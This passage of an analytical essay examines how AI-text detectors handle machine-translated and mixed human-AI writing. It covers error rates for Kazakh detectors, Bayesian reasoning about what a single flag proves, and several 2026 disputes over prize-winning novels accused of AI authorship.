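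Ozaman first tried five free detectors trained on English. The five wrongly flagged 0%, 11.8%, 25.5%, 59.3% and 81.4% of the human passages. The one that flagged none of them also failed to recognise any machine text. When Ozaman reset each detector's threshold to flag about 1% of human Kazakh text, none caught more than 1.3% of the machine-written passages.

Detectors trained on Kazakh did much better, but their thresholds needed correcting. One, based on the multilingual model mDeBERTa, almost always gave machine text a higher score than human text (AUROC 0.998). But at the usual threshold of 0.5, it flagged 7.6% of the human passages in the test as machine text.

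To calibrate the detector, Ozaman took 391 passages of local human writing on topics that had not appeared in the detector's training and raised the threshold until only 1% of them, about four, scored above it. This required no retraining and cut false flags on the test passages from 76 to 8 per 1,000. The detector still caught 98.8% of the text from models it had trained on and 83.5% of the text from others. Because the new threshold depends heavily on those few passages, the true rate of false flags could be from 1 to 37 per 1,000.

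Ozaman then applied calibrated detectors to the translations:

| Detector | Human text flagged | Translations flagged | Machine-written text flagged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| mDeBERTa, trained on Kazakh | 0.8% | 7.9% | 98.8% |
| Binoculars with Gemma 4 | 0.8% | 8.2% | 50.3% |
| Fast-DetectGPT with a Kazakh model | 0.6% | 0.3% | 9.8% |

The last column covers text by the four models that supplied the training data. Fast-DetectGPT flagged almost no translations, but it also missed most machine-written text. The other two detectors flagged translations about ten times as often as human text, though far less often than text composed by a model. A fourth detector, based on the model XLM-R, flagged 17% of the translations.

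These results contradict the general claim that AI translation doesn't trigger detectors. The mDeBERTa detector flagged about one in 13 translations, even though its threshold was strict enough that it flagged almost no other human writing. Calibrating on ordinary human text evidently doesn't protect people who used a translator. An institution that receives many translations would need to set the threshold with a sample that includes some translations from authors it can vouch for.

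Translation may not explain the whole difference. All the translations came from Russian web text, while the human passages also included encyclopedia articles, news and student work. Human translations of the same Russian pages would show how much of the effect comes from machine translation. The figures also combine NLLB's translations with those by LLMs, so they don't show whether LLM translations alone do better or worse.

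Ozaman, a native speaker, checked a random sample of 52 human passages and judged that five read like machine translation. If the detectors learned from similar passages labelled as human, they learned to classify translated text as human, which would lower the share they flag.

Other results in the study show that a calibrated detector can be reliable only under narrow conditions. The mDeBERTa detector caught only 47% of the text from one model adapted to Kazakh and 63% from another. It caught none of the machine text that Ozaman converted to Kazakhstan's new Latin alphabet until a program converted the text back to Cyrillic. At the usual threshold, it flagged 24% of human passages cut to 50 words as machine-written, partly because machine texts in its training data were shorter than human ones.

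Ozaman addressed these faults with a combined detector. It flags a text if either an improved mDeBERTa detector or Binoculars scores the text above a jointly set threshold. The combined detector flagged 0.9% of the human test passages and caught 85% of the text from the models used in training. Ozaman chose this combination after seeing the test results, so these figures are probably slightly too favourable. Ozaman did not test any commercial detectors.

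### Machine-written text that a program then translates

When a program translates an essay that a chatbot composed, a flag is correct, but the translation can make it less likely.

In the newspaper experiment, the 300 articles' AI scores fell by an average of 13% after GPT-4.1 translated them, though the size of the drop varied by language. Pangram's judgment of whether AI had been involved was the same for the translation and the English version in 83.2% of cases. Most of the mismatches were articles that it flagged in English but not in translation. If all of them were, translation removed the flag from about 50 of the 200 articles that Pangram had labelled mixed or AI-generated, or a quarter. The comparison measures consistency rather than accuracy, since nobody knew for certain how the journalists had produced the originals.

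Translation hides some machine text but not all of it, plausibly because the second system replaces the first model's words, including many of its stock phrases, but keeps the order of the points, the balance of the paragraphs and the choice of examples. A detector that relies mainly on wording will lose most of its evidence, while one that also responds to organisation will keep some.

Pangram reports in its model card for version 3.1 that the detector had become significantly better at recognising AI text that an AI had translated, but it gives no figures. Developers can work towards this by training a detector on translated chatbot text labelled as AI. If they also want it to classify translations of human writing as human, it must rely on features that survive translation. The better it does this, the less readers can learn from its verdict about the translation itself.

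Some misses have more to do with a text's language than with translation. Visokay and colleagues found that Pangram 4 missed many machine-written texts in languages other than English, even though these texts had not been translated. A "human" label is therefore weaker evidence of human authorship for a Polish or Kazakh text than for an English one.

### Why a translation can pass and still carry a trace

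Translate a Book argues that triggering a detector would be a sign that the AI had smoothed over the author's voice. Even if that were true, a translation can lose much of its author's voice without triggering anything, because Pangram's developers did not build the detector to measure that loss. Even after heavy smoothing, each sentence may be one that a person could easily have written.

Pangram describes AI detection as fundamentally "a problem of author identification". In the AI texts in its training data, LLMs selected and arranged the content. In a faithful AI translation, the human author did nearly all of that, so the text lacks much of what distinguishes AI texts from human ones in the training data.

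In the Kazakh test data, 86% of the human passages contained a digit, compared with 28% of the machine-written ones, because people writing real articles give dates, prices and scores. A translator keeps those numbers, so a machine translation of a human news story looks human on this feature. The mDeBERTa detector still worked well on passages without digits, so it had other evidence, but some of that may also have come from the content rather than the wording.

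Developers could train a detector to report translation. *Real, Fake, or Manipulated?* (2025) treats machine-translated articles as a separate category from articles that a model generated, paraphrased or "humanized". Its examples include LLM translations from Chinese, Spanish, Russian and French. Classifiers built to tell machine translations from human ones also find traces, especially when they have the source text.

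An ordinary detector's scores can show a trace of AI translation even when its labels do not. Suppose the scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 in each group, and average 0 for human texts, 1 for LLM translations and 8 for chatbot essays. With a threshold of 4, the detector flags about 3 in 100,000 human texts, 1 in 740 translations and nearly all the chatbot essays. A user who sees only the labels would conclude that translations look human. But with equal numbers of human texts and translations, classifying those that score above 0.5 as translations would be right 69% of the time. With 100 texts of each kind, the difference between the two average scores would be about seven times its standard error.

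Under the same assumptions, a shift of one standard deviation would also raise the share of flagged texts from 0.8% to 7.9%, which are the figures for the mDeBERTa detector in Kazakh. Real scores need not follow a bell curve, but the arithmetic shows that a detector set to flag very few texts can miss a difference that a stricter comparison would easily find. The raised scores in Translate a Book's US English passages could be such a difference.

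## What a detector's flag proves about one text

Error rates describe collections of texts, but an editor, teacher or prize jury usually has one flagged text and wants to know how likely it is that a machine wrote it. The false positive rate is a different probability, the chance that a detector flags a text written by a person.

### From an error rate to a probability

Bayes' rule converts one into the other. Let *b* be the base rate, *R* the recall and *F* the false positive rate. The chance that a flagged text is machine-written is

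*bR* / [*bR* + (1 − *b*)*F*]

The top of the fraction is the share of texts that the detector flags correctly, and the bottom is the share that it flags at all. Suppose that machines wrote 5% of 10,000 texts and that recall is 97%, the figure for Pangram 4.1 on fully machine-written documents. The detector then catches 485 of the 500 machine texts. The number of false flags among the 9,500 human texts depends on *F*:

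| False positive rate | Example of such a rate | Correct flags | False flags | Chance that a flagged text is machine-written |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.01% | Pangram 4 on old web pages | 485 | 1 | 99.8% |
| 0.17% | Pangram 3.3 on Google-translated academic texts | 485 | 16 | 97% |
| 1% | A common target when setting a threshold | 485 | 95 | 84% |
| 61.3% | Seven detectors on TOEFL essays in 2023 | 485 | 5,824 | 8% |

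In the last row, the flag is almost worthless, since the chance was already 5% before the test.

The base rate, meaning the share of texts that machines wrote, can matter just as much. With a false positive rate of 1%, a flagged text has a 99% chance of being machine-written if machines wrote half the texts, but only about a 50% chance if they wrote one in a hundred. Nobody has measured the base rate for prize-winning novels, so any exact probability that a flagged one is machine-written depends on a guess.

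The false positive rate is also uncertain. Pangram says that it makes one error in 24,000 samples (Pérez Colomé, 2026, *Can one AI unmask another?*). The literature professor Steven Mollmann counted 49 false positives among 36,282 human texts in 17 studies, or 0.14% (Pérez Colomé and Llaneras, 2026, *Can one AI tell if another has written a novel?*). Both rates are low, but Mollmann's is 32 times the company's. With the same base rate and recall as before, one flag in about 1,200 is wrong at the company's rate and one in 39 at Mollmann's.

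Neither average necessarily fits a particular text. The false-positive rate should come from human texts that resemble the disputed one in language, genre, length and the way they were produced. For example, the Kazakh detector based on mDeBERTa flagged 0.8% of ordinary human passages but 7.9% of machine translations. With its recall of 98.8% and a base rate of 5%, a flagged text has an 87% chance of being machine-written if the human texts are ordinary ones, but only a 40% chance if they are all machine translations.

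Small samples add to the uncertainty. Pangram's false-positive rate of 0.17% for Google-translated texts has a confidence interval of 0.004% to 0.93%, so the chance that a flagged text is machine-written could be anywhere from 85% to 99.9%.

### A flagged passage in a cleared essay

In July 2026 a reader accused the American essayist Freddie deBoer of using AI in a post about a year old. The reader's evidence was that the detector Pangram had labelled a passage of about 300 words on Ta-Nehisi Coates 100% AI, with high confidence. In *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, deBoer denies using AI for anything he publishes. He got the same result for the passage, but when he entered the whole post of about 5,000 words, Pangram labelled it 100% human, also with high confidence. He then cut the passage into smaller pieces, and Pangram labelled those human too.

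Pangram's percentage is the share of the text it attributes to AI, not the probability that AI was involved. If only the passage were machine-written, the essay should have scored about 6%, so the two results contradict each other.

Windowed scoring, which scores a text one segment at a time, can explain the contradiction. Pangram's founder told deBoer that version 3.3 used segments of roughly 150 to 350 words. The passage fills one or two segments when submitted alone. Within the essay, the segment boundaries may fall elsewhere, so that one segment combines half the passage with neighbouring prose that brings the score below the threshold.

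deBoer's own experiments fit this explanation. He took 239 words that he had written in 2017 and added 71 words by ChatGPT, which made the text 23% AI by word count. Pangram reported 100%. He also found that he could place AI text inside a longer human text and have Pangram label everything human.

The clean result for the essay is weak evidence about the passage, because a detector can miss a short insertion in a long text. The flag on the passage is also weak evidence, because the passage was short and someone had picked it out of thirty paragraphs. Pangram's founder agreed that a 100% AI result is much stronger evidence for a 5,000-word essay than for a single paragraph. Version 4 may be better at handling texts that mix human and AI writing.

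### Searching for a flag

Some accusations come from amateurs who run published writing through Pangram to expose AI use, as Ruberry (2026) describes in *Textual sleuths fight AI slop with Pangram*. The more texts they test, the more false flags they will find. The Mexican publisher Almadía received 2,204 novels for the prize it awarded in July 2026, according to Cuarto Poder's *Silva Rojas gana premio Almadía*. If people had written all the novels and the organisers had tested each one, Mollmann's false-positive rate of 0.14% would predict about three false flags.

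Testing more authors does not in itself weaken each flag, because the number of correct flags grows in step. The problem is greater when someone tests many pieces by one author and reports only the worst result. If the detector wrongly flags a share *F* of pieces, and its errors are independent, the chance that an honest author gets at least one flag on *k* pieces is

1 − (1 − *F*)*ᵏ*

deBoer estimates that he has published 1,200 posts since ChatGPT's release, with about 15 paragraphs each, or 18,000 paragraphs. At one error per 10,000 paragraphs, he should expect about two false flags, and the chance of at least one is 83%. Even if every author who used AI were certain to be flagged somewhere, finding one flagged paragraph in such an archive would raise the chance that the author had used AI only from 5% to 6%.

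The real figures would differ, because the rate of one in 10,000 comes from whole academic essays and detectors do worse on paragraphs. Errors also cluster, since a writer whose natural style resembles machine text may get many flags while most writers get none. But the calculation shows why accusers should disclose how many texts or excerpts they tested. One flag in 18,000 paragraphs is almost no evidence of AI use, but selecting only the worst result could not explain flags on half of an author's posts.

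### The disputed novels

*C'était ça ou mourir*, a French-language novel about migration by the Haitian-Canadian writer Thélyson Orélien, won the Fnac novel prize on 21 September 2026. Within hours, an anonymous X account that had submitted excerpts to the detector Pangram claimed that AI had written almost all of the novel. Yaktu's news digest *Thélyson Orélien nie avoir utilisé une IA pour écrire son roman* (2026) mentions tests that attributed 94% of a text to AI. 24matins' *Prix Fnac 2026* (2026) reports that other detectors disagreed.

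Pérez Colomé reports that Orélien denied the accusation, saying he had finished a first draft in 2019, before ChatGPT existed, and that readers had misunderstood imagery, repetition and rhythm from his Haitian and Caribbean literary tradition. The Académie Goncourt still removed the book from the selection for its own prize, judging that it was in all likelihood very largely the product of AI. Yaktu's *Le Goncourt retire « C’était ça ou mourir » de sa sélection* (2026) adds that Pangram's maker had no doubt that the text contained AI writing but acknowledged some statistical uncertainty.

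RTL's *Des erreurs inacceptables* (2026) reports that in October Orélien admitted to plagiarism in earlier writings but maintained that AI had not created a single sentence of the novel. His Canadian publisher, Boréal, had been helping him collect evidence of how he wrote the book. *Allégations d'IA* (Glorieux, 2026) reports that he gave up this effort, and that Boréal respected his decision but would have preferred definitive answers.

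On 21 October Boréal announced that AI had been used in the writing process after all, and ended its relationship with Thélyson Orélien. It cited traces in the novel's file metadata, which is information that software stores about a document (Fabris, 2026, *Thélyson Orélien a utilisé l'IA pour écrire son roman*). These traces are stronger evidence of AI use than a detector score because they come from the working files rather than the style. But they do not show exactly what the AI did (Legouge, 2026, *Cette fois, il ne s’agit plus d’un score*). Orélien still says he wrote the book himself (RTL, 2026, *Le livre a été écrit par moi*).

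According to KERA News' *SMU student loses book deal worth over $2 million* (2026), Jerry Falade, a Nigerian doctoral student in Dallas, lost a book deal after an editor accused him of using AI for parts of his debut crime novel. Nobody published a finding that AI had written the book. Fourteen bidders had competed for it, and the winning offer, from a Macmillan imprint, was reportedly worth more than $2 million for two books. Ruberry writes that Pangram got some of the credit for ending a lucrative book deal, apparently this one.

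When the agents withdrew the manuscript on 29 July, they said that they could no longer substantiate what Falade had told them about AI and that parts of his account had changed. They did not cite a score. Falade offered time-stamped drafts, written notes and dated WhatsApp messages about the book in his defence, according to SmarterArticles' *Guilty Until Proven Human* (2026). He called himself "completely innocent" in a statement quoted in Illingworth's *You Will Be Accused of Using AI* (2026).

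The Peruvian writer David Silva Rojas won the €20,000 Almadía prize for his short novel *Donde el agua trabaja*. In October the newspaper El País reported that Pangram had classed 99% of the text, which runs to more than 25,000 words, as AI-generated. Almadía suspended the book's launch, according to Crónica Central's *Editorial Almadía suspende la presentación de una novela premiada* (2026). Periódico Zócalo's *David Silva Rojas niega usar IA en la novela ganadora* reports that Silva Rojas insisted he had written and revised the novel himself.

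Almadía then examined materials from his writing process with the help of technologists, lawyers and linguistic experts. It concluded that AI had not written the novel and upheld the prize, according to Cuarto Poder's *Donde el agua trabaja no fue escrita con IA*. Almadía also asked El País for an apology, saying that the newspaper had not always clearly separated suspicion from proven fact.

The choice of excerpts cannot explain this flag, because the flag covered almost the whole book. At 150 to 350 words per segment, Pangram would have classified roughly 70 to 170 segments, nearly all in the same category. But these results are not independent. The segments share an author and a style, which the jury praised for its short sentences, so anything that misled the detector in one segment could have misled it in all of them. Almadía's review still conflicts with the score. The review used evidence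 that Pangram did not have, but the publisher had an interest in defending its own prize.

Sharing drafts does not always clear an author of suspicion. In November, a London literary agent wrote to colleagues about Kathryn O'Connor Mertens, whose debut novel had already sold in several countries. Kathleen Schmidt, who reproduced the letter in a Substack note, suggests that Pangram flagged the book while two other detectors did not. Mertens had said that she used no AI and had shared eleven drafts and a notebook of plans, but the agent still saw "a significant question-mark over the novel".

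### Translation as a defence

None of these authors appears to have blamed translation, and neither does the Zimbabwean writer Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza, whose story won the Caine Prize in October. The Week's *Pangram* (2026) reports that the detector Pangram flagged almost all of the story and that he says it is entirely his own work. The disputes therefore include no example of a translation defence succeeding or failing.

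Orélien's novel was due to be translated in more than 20 countries, according to *Top-selling novelist denies AI use, admits plagiarism 'mistakes'* (Rivet, 2026). If a detector flagged one of those translations, the cause could be the original text, the translator's software or an ordinary detector error.

Suppose an author says, "I wrote this in Polish, and an LLM only translated it," but an LLM may have composed the text. Bayes' rule can compare the two possibilities if we know how often the detector flags each kind of text. The table below assumes that half of the authors who give each explanation are telling the truth and that the rest had an LLM compose the text.

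| What the author says the LLM did | Flagged if true | Flagged if an LLM composed the text | Chance that the author is telling the truth, given a flag |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Translated it (Pangram, book passages) | 1% | 97% | 1% |
| Translated it (mDeBERTa, Kazakh) | 7.9% | 98.8% | 7% |
| Rewrote it (Pangram 3.2, English abstracts) | 64% | 97% | 40% |

These rates come from different studies and mostly from older detectors, so the last column is only a rough guide. For the book passages, the true value of the first figure could be as high as 4%, which would raise the last figure to 4% as well.

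As the table shows, the more reliably faithful AI translations pass a detector, the less believable it is that faithful translation caused a particular flag. An author who cites Translate a Book's 495 passes as evidence that AI translation is safe because it leaves no trace cannot also use those figures to explain a flag.

The defence is much more plausible if the author also asked the LLM to make the text more professional or more vivid. The last row measures rewriting within English, not translation, but it shows how often Pangram flags human writing that an LLM has reworded. This explanation may clear the author of having a chatbot invent the content, but the author is then admitting that the LLM did more than translate.

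A flag on a translation also cannot show whether a person or a chatbot wrote the Polish original. An author who is honest about the translation may still have had a chatbot write the original.

The original-language draft is better evidence because it lets a bilingual reader see what the model contributed. A dishonest author could fake this draft by translating the English back into Polish, so it also needs a version history.

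Dated versions of a text can provide evidence of how it was written. A cloud document that shows paragraphs being added, moved and deleted over several months is hard to fake. So is a copy that someone else received by email at the time. File dates on the writer's own computer are weaker evidence, because the writer can change them. A copy from 2019 that closely matched the published text of Orélien's novel would have been far better evidence than any detector score, because no chatbot of that time could have written it.

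Mertens's case shows the limits of drafts alone, since a chatbot can produce eleven drafts too. The record needs to show how one version became the next. Such a record may also count against the author, as the metadata did for Orélien. For a translation, the most useful record is the saved chat, which contains the Polish text, the instructions and the model's English.

An investigator can test whether AI translation explains a flag by repeating the translation with the same model and instructions, ideally several times, because the wording varies between runs. If the disputed English differs from the new versions much more than they differ from one another, it was probably changed after translation. If the detector flags none of the new versions, translation alone is unlikely to explain the flag.

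If the detector flags the new versions, the cause could still be a machine-written original. To check, the investigator should use the same method to translate something the author published before 2022. If the detector flags that too, the translation method or the author's style can trigger it even when a person wrote the original. This test takes little work, and an accused author can do it without waiting for the publisher. It works best if the model that made the first translation is still available, so authors should note which one they used.

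### Whether to act on a flag alone

One reason to act on a detector's result is its accuracy. Pérez Colomé and Llaneras cite at least seven independent evaluations of Pangram that found false positive rates of 0 to 0.2%. The calculations above show that a flag from a good detector on a long, ordinary text can be strong evidence, although Illingworth argues that a detector score proves nothing. The alternatives also have faults, since readers' suspicions have no measured error rate and investigating every submission would take more time than most editors have. Publishers also have a commercial reason to be strict, because US copyright law does not protect machine-generated material without sufficient human authorship, as SmarterArticles explains.

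But the errors are not spread evenly across writers. deBoer needed about fifteen minutes to write 100 words that Pangram labelled AI, and he argues that some people must write that way naturally. Pangram's founder objects that this is a deliberate trick, like putting a gun-shaped object through an airport scanner, and reveals little about ordinary errors. The trick does not measure the error rate, but deBoer's point is about which writers are wrongly flagged. A writer whose natural style resembles AI text may be flagged repeatedly, so testing a second work by the same writer is not an independent check.

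Accused writers also cannot examine the reasoning of a detector whose own makers call it a black box. Johnston (2026), in *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?*, reports that writers fear losing work or their reputation before they can prove a detector wrong. Some already change their prose to avoid being flagged. The journalist Alex Kirshner, quoted in The Week, checks his work in Pangram before publication and has rewritten sentences to pass.

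Much of this disagreement stems from differences in what happens after a flag. Suppose punishing an honest author is *C* times as bad as letting a machine-written text through. Acting on the flag alone then does less harm on average than ignoring it only if correct flags outnumber false ones by more than *C* to 1. In the first table, that ratio is about 30 to 1 at a false positive rate of 0.17% and 5 to 1 at 1%. A forum that rejects a post and lets the author appeal might reasonably set *C* at 5. For a university that expels a student or a publisher that ends a career, *C* could well be over 100. Neither ratio would then be enough, so they should treat the flag as a reason to ask for drafts.

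### Why a rule must mention translation

Knowing exactly how a text was produced does not settle whether its author broke a rule if the rule is ambiguous. "No AI-generated text" could prohibit LLM translation, since the LLM generated every English word, or permit it, since a person wrote the original work. If an author used an LLM only to translate, it would be true both that the ideas, scenes and structure were all human and that the author had used AI.

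LessWrong recommends direct LLM translation to people who are not fluent in English, while the American master's programme whose admissions essays GPTZero checked prohibits it. Whether a translated essay counts as misconduct therefore depends on the institution's rules, whatever a detector reports.

A workable rule would specify whether authors may use AI to translate their own writing, whether they must disclose it, and whether the model may improve the style while translating. It should also list the records to keep, such as the original, the instructions and the model's unedited output, because authors who learn of this requirement only after a detector flags their text may no longer have them.
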